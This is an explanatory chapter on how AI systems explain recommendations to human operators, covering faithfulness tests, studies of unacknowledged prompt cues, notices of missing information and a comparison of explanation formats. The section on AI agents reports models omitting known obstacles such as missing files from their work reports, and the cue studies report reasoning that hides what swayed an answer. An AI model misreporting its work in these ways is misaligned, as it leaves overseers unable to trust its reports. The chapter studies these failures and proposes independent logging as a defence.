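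When the output is a number, the test can also show how much of the result a reason accounts for. Researchers measure how far the output moves when the stated input is removed ("comprehensiveness") and how closely that input alone reproduces the output ("sufficiency"). In the earlier flood model, removing the report cuts the estimate from 75% to 15%, so the report clearly matters. The report alone gives only 45%, so an explanation that mentions only the report gives a real reason but is incomplete.

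Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, automated this kind of test with an AI agent that edits prompts and counts how often a behaviour recurs. In one case, the language model Gemma-3-27B explained a short program containing a random-number function. It got the function's range wrong in 26 of 30 runs, for instance giving 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. The function's inputs were misleadingly named "max" and "min". When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30 runs.

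Each investigation took 5 to 15 such experiments and cost about one or two dollars. An organisation could afford that for a sample of recommendations, but the experiments would probably take too long to run while a dispatcher waits. When Karvonen and colleagues gave another AI agent three tools for reading the model's internal activity, it predicted the effects of edits no better than it did from the transcript alone, so the tools were not a substitute for the experiments.

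A stated reason can be real even if removing it leaves the output unchanged. If route A has both a flood report and a closed bridge, either is enough to exclude it, so removing only one makes no difference. The tester has to try removing both.

### Predicting the system's next answer

A faithful explanation should also help people predict what the system will do in similar cases. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured this as follows:

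1. A language model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. A second model sees the question and answer but not the explanation, and predicts what the first model will answer for a similar patient.
3. The second model predicts again with the explanation.
4. The researchers compare both predictions with the first model's actual answer.

The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

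(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, for example, they deliver 9 of a possible 30 points, or 30%.

The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases. They used cases from real datasets because edited records can describe medically impossible patients. The models' explanations provided 11% to 37% of the possible improvement. Part of the shortfall arose because models sometimes give different answers to the same question, which no explanation could predict. Even allowing for this, the explanations left out a lot.

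Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one example, GPT-5.2 was asked about a car that would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. It chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, although anyone relying on that principle would have predicted that it would continue.

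A model's own explanations were only slightly more useful for predicting its behavior than those written by other models that had given the same answer, with an advantage of 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves. That may be right, but another model could have supplied most of the predictive value.

People may gain less from explanations than the predicting models did. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict how GPT-4, now an old model, would answer altered questions. With explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a difference that could easily be chance, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. They saw the explanations second, so some of the added confidence may have come from considering the question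 twice. The added confidence still matters, because an operator who feels able to predict a system has little reason to check it.

### Planting a cue in the prompt

Researchers can also add something that may sway a model's answer and check whether its rationale mentions it. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a cue that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the cue was presumably the reason, and a faithful rationale should mention it.

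Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023 and found that cues such as an expert's suggested answer changed models' answers without appearing in their reasoning. In 2025, Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* applied the method to models trained to reason at length. When a cue changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39%.

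Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, which is also the source here for those earlier results, extended the test to 12 models whose weights are public. Across 498 questions and six types of cue, the models switched to the suggested answer 10,276 times. They acknowledged the cue in 69.7% of these cases, with individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. Larger models were not consistently better. The type of cue made a large difference:

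| What the cue told the model | Cases in which the reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| A data tag marked "answer key" gives this answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer from the key without authorisation | 79.4% |

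Models were least likely to acknowledge the cue that most resembles last week's plan in the relief planner's prompt. Organisations often include their earlier decisions in a language model's context, so this result matters more to operators than the one about stolen answer keys.

The rates depend heavily on the method. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost double Anthropic's, probably in part because Young's cues were more explicit. Classifying the same responses in a second way raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. So these figures don't show that models became more faithful between 2025 and 2026.

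Operators may also see less than the researchers did. In a rougher keyword search, Young found mentions of the cue in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but a final answer may omit the cue because it is short. Either way, an operator who sees only that answer doesn't learn about the cue.

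Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a rationale that omits a cue may be incomplete without being unfaithful, since no short text can list everything that influenced a model. They sampled many rationales for each question. The chance that at least one of 16 rationales mentioned the professor cue was close to 90% for a small Gemma model, but stayed below 50% for the two other small models they tested. With the less conspicuous cues, extra samples barely raised the chance of a mention for any of the three. They also found that replacing the reasoning with three dots often changed the answer, so the reasoning influenced the answer even when it left out the cue.

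This is a good objection to calling such rationales fabrications, but it offers less reassurance to an operator, because a rationale that omits the deciding factor still leads the operator to check something else. Cue tests may also become less informative, since Mayne and colleagues point out that newer models are swayed by planted cues less often. Evaluators reported in late 2026 that visible reasoning was becoming a less complete record of how the newest models reach their answers.

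### What wrong explanations do to people

Experiments on people have mostly tested explanations that were factually wrong or did not fit the advice, which is different from being unfaithful. In *Imperfections of XAI* (Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues, 2025), 136 people identified birds from photographs, first alone and then with an AI's answer and an explanation. Each person saw 12 birds, and the AI was right about six. The explanation was either a sentence describing the bird or three similar photographs. Half the explanations were incorrect, meaning the sentence did not fit the species the AI had named, or at least two of the photographs showed other species.

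| Final accuracy of non-experts | Correct explanations | Incorrect explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 48.8% | 42.9% |
| Photographs | 49.3% | 36.7% |

These gaps are only suggestive, because the main statistical analysis found no significant effect of incorrect explanations on overall accuracy.

The clearest result comes from experts who had identified the bird correctly before the AI gave them wrong advice. They kept their right answer 57% of the time when the photographs were "incorrect", but only 29% of the time when the photographs were "correct", meaning that they all showed the wrong species the AI had named. The matching photographs persuaded experts to abandon a right answer, while the mismatched ones seem to have warned them that the advice might be wrong. In some cases the "incorrect" photographs even showed the true species, and they may have reflected the AI's confusion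 more accurately than a matching set would have.

Doctors can make the same mistake. In *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024), 85 doctors and medical students judged chest X-rays with an AI that was right 70% of the time. When the AI was wrong but radiologists had rated its written explanation as relatively accurate, participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI than when they had no explanation. An explanation can describe an image accurately and still accompany a wrong diagnosis, just as a true flood report accompanied the wrong route.

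### When an unfaithful reason is good enough

One reply is that operators need to make the right decision and don't need an accurate account of the software. Jacovi and Goldberg themselves imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when it is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. The highlights would misrepresent the system's reasoning, but users would soon learn from them when to trust it.

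The reply holds when the operator can check whether the stated claims are true and those claims are enough to make the decision. For example, the highlighted sentence about Einstein's birthplace proves the answer regardless of how the system found it. Similarly, a planner who can confirm the travel times and road conditions for routes A, B and C can choose the best one without knowing why the software preferred B.

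It fails when the claims are true but don't determine the answer, as when the flood report ruled out A but not B or C. It also fails when the operator can't check the claims. Palod and colleagues gave 125 people science and mathematics problems that were mostly too hard for them, with AI answers that were right half the time. Their figures imply that people accepted about 53% of wrong answers with no explanation, 58% with an argument for the answer and 55% with the model's full reasoning. The groups were too small to show that the explanations made people worse at catching errors, but the explanations clearly didn't help much.

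Sometimes the decision depends on the model's real reason. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. If the model relied on something the law forbids, an acceptable stated reason would hide the problem, even if its facts were accurate. An engineer who wants to correct the system also needs the real reason, because fixing a stated cause that isn't the real one won't stop the error.

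When a language model writes the explanation, it is safest to have it only put into words what conventional software has computed, as in Fouilhé and colleagues' planning tool. The relief planner's screen could read: "A is closed, according to a flood report. B takes 130 minutes and misses the deadline. C takes 110 minutes. If A is open, take A." The planner can check each figure, and the software can confirm the last sentence by changing A's status to open and solving the problem again.

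## Showing what the system did not consider

The relief planner's screen can leave out the fact that matters even if everything it shows is correct. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example in 1954. A formula takes facts about a professor, such as age and academic field, and gives a 90% chance that the professor will go to the cinema tonight. Then the family doctor reports that the professor has just broken a leg. The 90% is no longer a good estimate, even though the formula is sound and its inputs are accurate, because the formula has no input for broken legs.

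Meehl warned against overruling formulas freely. A broken leg is rare, easy to confirm and almost decisive, but most reasons for making an exception are weaker. In 1989 Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust argued in *Science* that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions, so their wrong changes outnumber the right ones.

A calculation with invented figures shows how easily overruling a system can add more errors than it corrects. Suppose a routing system makes 1,000 recommendations, each a choice between two roads. In 20 cases, a fact outside the system makes its choice wrong. The other 980 choices are right. The planner spots such a fact in 18 of the 20 cases, but also wrongly sees one in 5% of the other cases, which makes 49. Overruling all 67 recommendations corrects 18 errors and creates 49, so the planner makes 949 correct decisions, compared with 980 if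 the planner had accepted every recommendation. To do better than that, the planner would have to keep false alarms below 18, or under 2% of the correct recommendations.

A planner who thinks they have found a broken leg therefore needs to know whether the fact is true, whether it would change the choice, and whether the system has already allowed for it. A phone call can settle whether route A is open, and solving the problem again with A open shows whether the choice changes. But planners often can't tell what the system has allowed for. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2023) cites interviews with child-abuse hotline workers who were unsure what information their risk model had and wanted the interface to make this clearer.

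### Six kinds of omitted information

"Information the system did not consider" covers several different failures, and software can detect some of them much better than others.

| Kind | Example from the relief case | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs never collected | The phone call about route A | A comparison of the system's input list with what planners use |
| Inputs missing, stale or corrupted this time | The roadworks list for B, last updated on Friday | Missing-value flags, time stamps, range checks |
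| Cases unlike the training data | A high river after a dry week | An out-of-distribution score |
| Options not searched | Splitting the load between two vans | Search limits and the list of actions the system can plan |
| Goals and constraints not modelled | A clinic on route C that is short of supplies | A comparison of the system's goals with the planner's |
| Steps that failed during the work | A file of bridge weight limits that would not open | A log of the software's calls to files and other tools |

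### Gaps that software can detect

The FDA's guidance on clinical software recommends flagging missing values. Software can do this easily if it flags them before filling them in. Many systems fill in a missing value with an average so that the model can run, and the operator then sees what looks like an ordinary estimate.

An empty list can be ambiguous. "No roadworks on B" may mean that the road office looked and found none, or that its data feed stopped on Friday. If the office sends a regular message even when nothing has changed, the software can detect when the feed has stopped.

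Each input needs its own rule for when its time stamp is too old. A river reading that normally arrives every 15 minutes is suspect after an hour, while a bridge's weight limit may stay valid for years. The software should also store the time of the observation separately from the time the record arrived. Otherwise a six-hour-old sighting will look new when a clerk enters it. Range checks catch impossible values, such as a truck speed of 600 km/h, but they would miss a load of 3 tonnes that someone entered as 2.

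An out-of-distribution score measures how far a case lies from those in the training data. Checking each input separately isn't enough, because two ordinary values can make a strange combination. One standard measure, the Mahalanobis distance, takes account of how the inputs usually move together. For two inputs it is

*D*² = (*a*² − 2*rab* + *b*²) / (1 − *r*²),

where *a* and *b* are the inputs' distances from their averages in standard deviations, and *r* is the correlation between them.

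Suppose the flood model receives river level and rainfall, which have a correlation of 0.8 in its training data. Today the river is two standard deviations above average and rainfall is one below. Then *D*² = (4 + 3.2 + 1)/0.36 = 22.8, so *D* is about 4.8. If rainfall were one standard deviation *above* average instead, *D* would be only 2.2. If both inputs follow bell curves, about 8% of days have a *D* of at least 2.2, but only about one in 90,000 has a *D* as high as today's. Perhaps a dam upstream has released water, and the training data included no such releases. The model may still produce an estimate that looks as precise as any other.

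The apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms in the house-price experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues was this kind of case. A recommendation can still be right when the score is high. A low score covers only the inputs the model has, so the professor's broken leg would not have changed the score.

Planning software can report how thorough its search was. Suppose it searches a large network of small roads and stops after ten seconds with a 95-minute route. Many optimisation methods also calculate a bound, which in this case might prove that no permitted route takes less than 88 minutes. The screen could then read: "Search stopped early. A better route could save at most 7 minutes." This helps the planner decide whether to let the search continue. The bound applies only to actions in the model, so if the system can plan only for single trucks, searching longer will not produce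 a plan with two vans.

### Gaps that designers must list in advance

Software can list its inputs, goals and possible actions, but it can't identify which of the things it leaves out matter. The relief system, for example, has no data on phone calls from drivers or the colour of the truck. Someone who knows the work has to decide which of these omissions to show the operator.

Designers can start by watching operators and noting everything they consult, then comparing their notes with the system's inputs. In one of Holstein and colleagues' examples, an algorithm uses only brain-wave readings to predict whether a comatose patient will recover after cardiac arrest, while the physician also has other test results, a gap this comparison would reveal. Designers can also list the plans operators make that the software cannot express, and the goals they weigh against speed, such as the needs of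 a clinic.

Some of this knowledge is difficult to record. Teachers who use classroom software notice body language, and hotline workers hear how a caller describes a family. Holstein and colleagues suggest that an interface could remind the operator to consider such information without requiring them to enter a value. They also warn that people may reason badly about it. For example, a physician may misread the emotional state of a patient from a different background, and a reminder to consider it could then add bias to the decision.

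A complete list of what the system did not consider would be too long to read. A designer might include only facts that operators sometimes know when the system doesn't, and that could plausibly change a recommendation. The designer can test whether a fact changes recommendations by rerunning past cases with that fact changed.

### Telling people what a model could not see

Holstein and colleagues tested whether it helps to tell people which facts a model lacks. They asked 664 adults in the United States to estimate house prices, recruiting them through an online research platform and social media groups for people interested in housing. Each participant received $6, and the most accurate 10% received another $6.

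Participants saw eight features of each house and a price predicted by a simple statistical model. The researchers withheld three of these features from the model: the rating of materials and finish, the number of full bathrooms, and the type of heating. This reduced its accuracy from 80.63% to 69.77%. They balanced the houses so that the missing features would have raised the model's prediction for half of them and lowered it for the other half, so participants couldn't succeed by always guessing above the model.

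Everyone priced 12 houses for practice, learning the actual price after each, and then 12 more without feedback. The researchers assigned participants at random to three groups:

- **No prompt:** participants were not told that the model lacked anything.
- **One prompt:** a message at the start of practice named the three features the model lacked.
- **Repeated prompts:** participants saw the same message at the start and beside every house, with the three features highlighted in yellow.

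The repeated prompts seem to have changed how people reached their estimates. The researchers tried to reproduce each group's estimates from only the model's prediction and the three hidden features. With repeated prompts, the error of this reconstruction fell by almost half, entirely because of participants who had spent a lot of time browsing homes for sale. In the other groups, many of these experienced participants had little confidence in the model, and some ignored it. Holstein and colleagues conclude that the prompts led experienced participants to combine the model's prediction with the information it lacked. That is plausible, but the error would also have fallen if the prompts had just made their guesses less erratic. Less experienced participants gave more weight to the materials rating when they saw repeated prompts.

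Accuracy did not improve significantly. On average, participants in every group came closer to the actual price than the model did:

| Group | How much closer than the model, on average |
|---|---|
| No prompt | $17,466 |
| One prompt | $15,560 |
| Repeated prompts | $20,226 |

The group given repeated prompts had the best result, but chance could explain its lead over the group given no prompt. Everyone saw the model's predictions, so the experiment also can't show whether people did better with the model than they would have alone.

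A single prompt increased errors among less experienced participants, but the effect was small (0.035 of a standard deviation) and only just statistically significant. The analysis accounted for differences between houses but not between people, so it treated each person's 12 estimates as independent. This usually makes results look more certain than they are, so the increase in errors may not be real.

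Holstein and colleagues suggest that, if the effect is real, the single prompt may have reduced trust in the model without showing people how to use it better. Less experienced participants who saw this prompt also gave higher prices overall. They may have taken the missing information as a reason to raise the price, even though the hidden features should have lowered it for half the houses. The repeated prompts named the hidden features beside every house, which may have limited people's doubts to those features.

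### Why the prompts did not improve accuracy

Participants who saw the prompt read that the model did not use the number of bathrooms, but everyone could already see that number on screen, in a table of only eight items. Even without a prompt, people learned during practice that the model was sometimes far off, and many adjusted for bathrooms or materials. Across the three groups, 80% of participants mentioned at least one feature hidden from the model when they described their method.

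Real operators often have a harder task. Hotline workers have hundreds of items to look through, and many operators don't find out promptly whether a decision was right. Holstein and colleagues expect prompts to help more under those conditions, which is reasonable but untested. The experiment also didn't test cases like the relief planner's, where the decisive fact comes by telephone and isn't on the screen.

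The prompt also didn't indicate how much to adjust the price, which is difficult to judge. One participant "assumed the model is taking an average stance" on the missing features and moved the price up or down from there. This method is sensible but can overshoot, because the model's price already partly reflects missing features that are correlated with the ones it uses.

Suppose the price of a house is *bx* + *cz*, where the model has *x* but not *z*. A model trained without *z* will in effect predict *bx* + *c* E(*z*|*x*), where E(*z*|*x*) is the typical value of *z* among houses with that *x*. The right correction is therefore

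*c* [*z* − E(*z*|*x*)].

Suppose each point of the materials rating adds $20,000 and the average house scores 6. This house scores 8, but it is new, and houses of its age average 7.5. Someone who compares it with the overall average would add $40,000 to the model's estimate. The right correction is $10,000, because the model's estimate already reflects most of the difference through the year of construction.

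Holstein and colleagues call this mistake "double counting". They did not observe it, but their experiment gave people little opportunity to make it. Heating was the feature that added least to what the model already had, and ten of the 12 practice houses had the same type of heating. Prompts did encourage inexperienced people to use heating during practice, but these people had stopped using it by the test, presumably because the feedback showed that it didn't help.

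A relief planner has no such feedback. If a driver reports water in the fields beside route A, the planner might treat it as new evidence of a flood, even though the system's river reading may already account for it. A notice should therefore also mention related information the system has: "No reports from drivers. River level included."

A later experiment indirectly supports showing people the situation itself. *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (Srivastava and Feigh, 2024) used data from 180 people who chose trajectories for a spacecraft's entry, descent and landing, with advice from an imperfect AI. Each person saw context (information about the task and its surroundings), a one-sentence explanation of the advice, both or neither. Context and explanations led to similar agreement on final decisions, but people who saw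 the context relied less on wrong advice and were better at identifying the conditions in which the AI made errors.

This result is limited evidence about notices of missing information. The context consisted of information the AI had already used, so it helped people judge the situation for themselves without telling them what the AI lacked. In addition, the data for the context-only and no-help groups came from earlier experiments, so differences between the participants may explain part of the result.

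### Obstacles that AI agents leave out

An AI agent that carries out a long task can omit information in a way the routing system could not. It may try to open a file, fail, carry on without it, and then write a report that doesn't mention the failure.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that, in two tests, the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception", and its summary describes the models as "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". Mowshowitz (2026) repeats this summary in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. On most other alignment tests, the new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra.

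The word "known" matters because a system can only report gaps it has information about. The relief system had no information about the phone call, but an agent that can't open a file has received an error message, which its report leaves out.

OpenAI found that adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. This takes little effort, and any organisation that uses agents should probably try something similar. But some omissions remain, and an operator reading a single report can't tell whether it contains one.

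An agent may lose details of some failures before it writes its report. During a long session, it may summarise its earlier work to free up space in its memory. When OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra, it noted that each summary can leave out details, such as why a fix failed. In Codex, that model can keep notes from one stretch of work to the next. The notes help it retain details, but the agent still decides what to write in them.

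A log made by ordinary software is safer, because it doesn't depend on the agent's account. It could work like this:

1. Before the agent starts, designers list the checks that every recommendation needs.
2. The software around the agent records each attempt to read a file or query a service, along with the result and the date of the data.
3. It marks a check as complete only if the attempt returned usable, current data from the right source.
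4. The screen shows every incomplete check, whatever the agent's report contains.

Suppose an agent has planned the relief delivery and its report reads "Route B is clear."

| Required check | Entry in the log | Message to the planner |
|---|---|---|
| Road status for A, B and C | Received. Latest report on A is from 06:10. | No report on A since 06:10 |
| Roadworks on B | Received. List dated Friday. | Roadworks on B not checked since Friday |
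| Bridge weight limits on B | File not found | Bridge weight limits on B not checked |
| River level | Timed out, then received on second attempt | None |

The planner doesn't need to hear about the river reading, because the second attempt worked. Listing every error would make the missing weight limits hard to notice among problems the agent had already solved.

The log must record which data the agent used as well as whether the attempt succeeded. If the agent couldn't find this year's weight limits and opened last year's instead, a log that recorded only the outcome would show a success. An empty reply from a working service can also look like a success. The software can report a missing check only if someone put that check on the list.

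### A "not considered" notice for the relief planner

The relief planner's notice could appear directly below the recommendation of route B:

> The system did not consider whether A has reopened, the bridge weight limits on B, or any roadworks on B since Friday. It has had no report on A since 06:10 and has no information from drivers. If the road office confirms that A is open, the truck should take A, which would save 35 minutes. The file of weight limits for B was missing, so the truck should not use B until someone confirms that the bridges can carry it loaded. If roadworks on B cause a delay of more than 25 minutes, the truck will miss the deadline.

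Each item lists a missing fact, why it is missing and what would change the decision. RoboLeader's dated reports did not include what would change the decision. A planner who wants more detail could open a second list of the vehicles and routes the system cannot plan for and the needs it doesn't count, such as those of the clinic on route C.

Many organisations would write a shorter disclaimer: "This recommendation may not reflect all relevant information. Please use your own judgement." It can't help the planner pick out the wrong recommendations because it is true of every recommendation. Suppose 20% of recommendations are wrong. A disclaimer on all of them leaves the planner's estimate of the chance of an error at 20%. If a warning instead appears on 60% of the wrong recommendations and 10% of the right ones, the chance of an error is 0.12/(0.12 + 0.08), or 60%, when the warning appears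 and 10% when it doesn't.

The line "The system has no information from drivers" is useful here because the recommendation depends on whether A is closed, which a driver might know. The line is equally true every day, but when B would be the best route even with A open, it is just another disclaimer and the software should leave it out.

The same rule helps keep warnings rare enough that people read them. If each of the six kinds of omission triggers a warning on 10% of recommendations, independently of the others, then about 47% of recommendations (1 − 0.9⁶) will carry at least one, and planners would soon learn to scroll past the warnings. If only a fifth of those omissions could change the recommendation, and the software shows only those, the figure falls to about 11%.

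Designers can test whether a line about missing information is specific enough by placing it beside a different recommendation. "No report on A since 06:10" would make sense only beside a plan that involves A, so it is more specific than "Data may be out of date", which would fit any plan.

A specific notice can still lead to bad overrides. If the notice were "A may have reopened", a planner who has had no phone call might send the truck down A on a guess, which would be a case of Meehl's imaginary broken leg. The notice above makes the new route conditional on A being open and refers the planner to the road office. A planner who has just heard from a driver has a reason to call the office.

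When the software finds no gaps, a blank space could suggest that nothing is missing. The panel could instead read "All required checks completed with current data", which the log can support. It should not read "No missing information", because the software cannot verify that.

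## Choosing between a bare recommendation, a probability and a written rationale

The relief planner's notice gives its reasons in full sentences. The screen could instead show only the recommendation ("Take route B") or add a probability ("Take route B: 80% likely to be the best route"). It could also show a longer rationale, an explanation in connected prose that a language model now usually writes. The format can change how often operators accept correct recommendations. It can also change error recovery, the share of wrong recommendations that operators reject and replace with the right answer.

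The 80% is the chance that the recommendation is right, which is easy to confuse with the chance that the plan will succeed. Route B could give a 90% chance of arriving on time and still be the wrong choice, because A is open and 35 minutes faster.

In 2021, Bansal and colleagues had people judge reviews and answer law-school admission questions with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. The advice helped, but adding explanations didn't help further and made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong. A meta-analysis of 370 results by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) also found no significant gain from explanations, and found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than whichever was better alone. Most of those experiments came before language models could write fluent rationales, and newer experiments have tested whether such rationales help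 more.

### How the two rates combine

Let *p* be the share of recommendations that are right, *A* the share of right recommendations that operators accept, and *R* their error recovery. The share of correct final decisions is

*F* = *pA* + (1 − *p*)*R*.

Many formats raise *A* and lower *R*. If a format raises *A* by *a* and lowers *R* by *r*, it improves decisions overall only when

*p* > *r* / (*a* + *r*).

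The best format can therefore depend on how accurate the system is, even if people respond to each format in exactly the same way.

### Visual puzzles and logic questions

*The Persuasion Paradox* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides the sharpest contrast between formats. In one experiment, people chose which of eight patterns was missing from a grid. In another, they answered logic questions from the LSAT, the US law-school admission test. Each person had ten difficult items, and the AI was right on six. Each format had a group of only 20 people.

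| Shown with the AI's answer | Accepted right answers | Error recovery | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Visual puzzles** | | | |
| Language model's rationale | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Probability of each option | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| **Logic questions** | | | |
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
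| Language model's rationale | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

On the puzzles, people who saw only the AI's answer got 53.5% right, and people without any AI got 24.6%.

The large gap in recovery on the puzzles is based on only 80 chances per group to correct an error (20 people with four wrong answers each). People made 13 corrections with rationales and 30 with probabilities. The original paper argued that fluent explanations raise confidence and reliance without reliably improving accuracy. According to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), an August 2026 revision reported no significant difference in recovery across the four kinds of AI support (*p* = .055) and concluded that no single form of support works everywhere. The revision also dropped "persuasion" from the title, which became *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration*.

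Another weakness of the comparison is that the two formats used different models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote rationales for its own answers, while the probabilities came from DCNet, a neural network trained on this kind of puzzle. The researchers also selected puzzles separately for each format so that each model gave six right answers and four wrong ones. Claude's errors may therefore have been harder to correct than DCNet's, regardless of whether people saw a rationale or a probability.

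A smaller experiment with 27 people avoided this problem by showing each person the AI's answer first and an explanation afterwards. The explanation was a heatmap for half the task and a rationale for the other half. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when the answer appeared, then stayed about the same (48.8%) after the explanation, while confidence rose slightly. When people had initially disagreed with an AI that was wrong, they were right 33.7% of the time both before and after the explanation. The explanations did no visible harm to people's ability to recover from the AI's errors, though an experiment this small could easily have missed some.

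Even if the puzzle results are taken at face value, probabilities lead to more correct answers than rationales only when the AI is right less than about 72% of the time. Rationales raised acceptance of right answers by 8.4 points and lowered recovery from wrong ones by 21.3, so the break-even accuracy is 21.3/(8.4 + 21.3). If the AI had been right 80% of the time and people had responded in the same way, rationales would have led to 70.6% correct answers and probabilities to 68.1%.

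On the logic questions, rationales did best on both rates, so they would do best at any level of AI accuracy. The differences in overall accuracy were statistically significant. The evidence on recovery is less certain because the paper reports the same test statistic (22.30) for recovery and accuracy, which suggests a copying error. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) cites a second, less favourable LSAT experiment by Bo and colleagues, in which people improved with a language model's help but still finished 4% below the model alone.

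Cohen and colleagues attribute the contrast between their two tasks to the form of the reasoning. An LSAT argument is already in words, so a reader can compare each step of a rationale with the question. For a visual puzzle, the reader must first turn sentences into shapes and positions, much as Vasconcelos and colleagues' participants did when given a maze path as a list of moves.

The rationales also differed in content. The researchers asked the model to justify its best choice for the puzzles, but to write one or two sentences on every option for the logic questions, so the logic rationales covered the right answer even when the model chose a wrong one. This may explain much of the good recovery on the LSAT, but the experiment did not separate its effect from that of the task.

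### When a probability is informative

Probabilities helped less on the logic questions because the language model, when the researchers asked for its confidence in each option, usually reported very high confidence in its answer, whether it was right or wrong. DCNet's probabilities for the puzzles were more spread out and followed its accuracy more closely, although nobody had calibrated them.

Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations and 80 are right. It shows a probability of 95% beside 60 of them, of which 57 are right, and 58% beside the other 40, of which 23 are right. An operator who accepts the first group and decides the rest alone, with 70% accuracy, makes 57 + 28 = 85 correct decisions. Accepting every recommendation would give 80. If the system showed 95% beside all 100, the operator could not tell which 40 need attention.

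Showing a probability for every option can also help people find the right answer when the AI's recommendation is wrong. People shown probabilities corrected 37.5% of the AI's errors on the puzzles, more than the 24.6% that people got right without AI. The option the AI ranked second may often have been correct, though the paper does not report how often.

Cohen and colleagues also calculated what would happen if software used the AI's answer whenever its probability was more than ten percentage points above that of the next answer, and the person's answer otherwise. For the group that saw probabilities, this rule would have raised accuracy from 60.5% to 69.5%. People had evidently overruled many AI answers with a clear lead in probability. Many organisations can't adopt such a rule, because an operator must approve each decision, but they could use it to choose which recommendations to send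 for a closer check.

Like the formula in Meehl's example, a probability takes no account of facts the model lacks, such as the phone call about route A.

### Judgements that are hard to check

Many rationales support judgements that nobody can verify at the time. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, tested such rationales in a real competition for ideas to improve health equity. The 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions to pass or reject 48 proposals. They worked without AI, with a bare recommendation from GPT-4, or with a recommendation and a rationale.

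Evaluators with AI were 19% more likely to side with its recommendations, especially when it recommended rejection. AI recommendations led to better decisions than no AI, but adding a rationale didn't improve decisions further. An earlier version of the study, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues' *The Narrative AI Advantage*, separates factual criteria from matters of opinion. A rationale made no difference to how often evaluators agreed when GPT-4 recommended rejecting a proposal on factual grounds, but it made them 12 percentage points more likely to follow a recommendation to reject based on opinion.

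*AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a later account by the technology consultancy Okoone, describes a worse result for rationales. Bare recommendations brought evaluators' decisions closer to those of four experts, but adding a rationale removed the gain. Evaluators who saw rationales passed fewer weak proposals but rejected substantially more that the experts would have passed. Evaluators agreed with the AI roughly 75% of the time in both formats, so an organisation that tracked only the acceptance rate would have missed the change. The experts' opinions are an uncertain standard, since nobody yet knows which proposals will succeed.

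Making a rationale's wording neutral may not be enough, even though persuasive wording might seem to be the cause. Marusich and colleagues gave 320 people descriptions of students or workers and asked them to predict whether the student would pass a course or whether the worker earned more than a set amount. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction. One group saw only the prediction, and the other three also saw a neutral, a mildly persuasive or an extremely persuasive rationale. The researchers drew the cases from a set on which the model was right about 70% of the time.

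People's accuracy did not differ significantly between the formats. They followed the AI more often when it gave a rationale, most clearly when the rationale was neutral. Rationales written to be extremely persuasive had less effect, perhaps because people distrusted the exaggerated language. These rationales also slowed people's decisions. Much of the increase in reliance came from people following wrong predictions. This last result comes from an exploratory analysis, but it would explain why following a fairly accurate AI more often did not make people more accurate.

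Readers had little to check in this task. A rationale might mention that a student has no previous failures and studies five to ten hours a week. Readers can see both facts on the screen, but those facts don't establish that the student will pass.

### Lay people and physicians

Medical experiments provide more evidence on expertise. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025, later published in *Nature Medicine*), Xu, Hu and colleagues asked 623 lay people to distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. Each person saw 12 photographs, and the AI was right about ten of them. Even the simplest format showed the AI's confidence along with its prediction, so the experiment did not test a bare recommendation.

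| Shown to lay people | Change in accuracy when AI was right | Change when AI was wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
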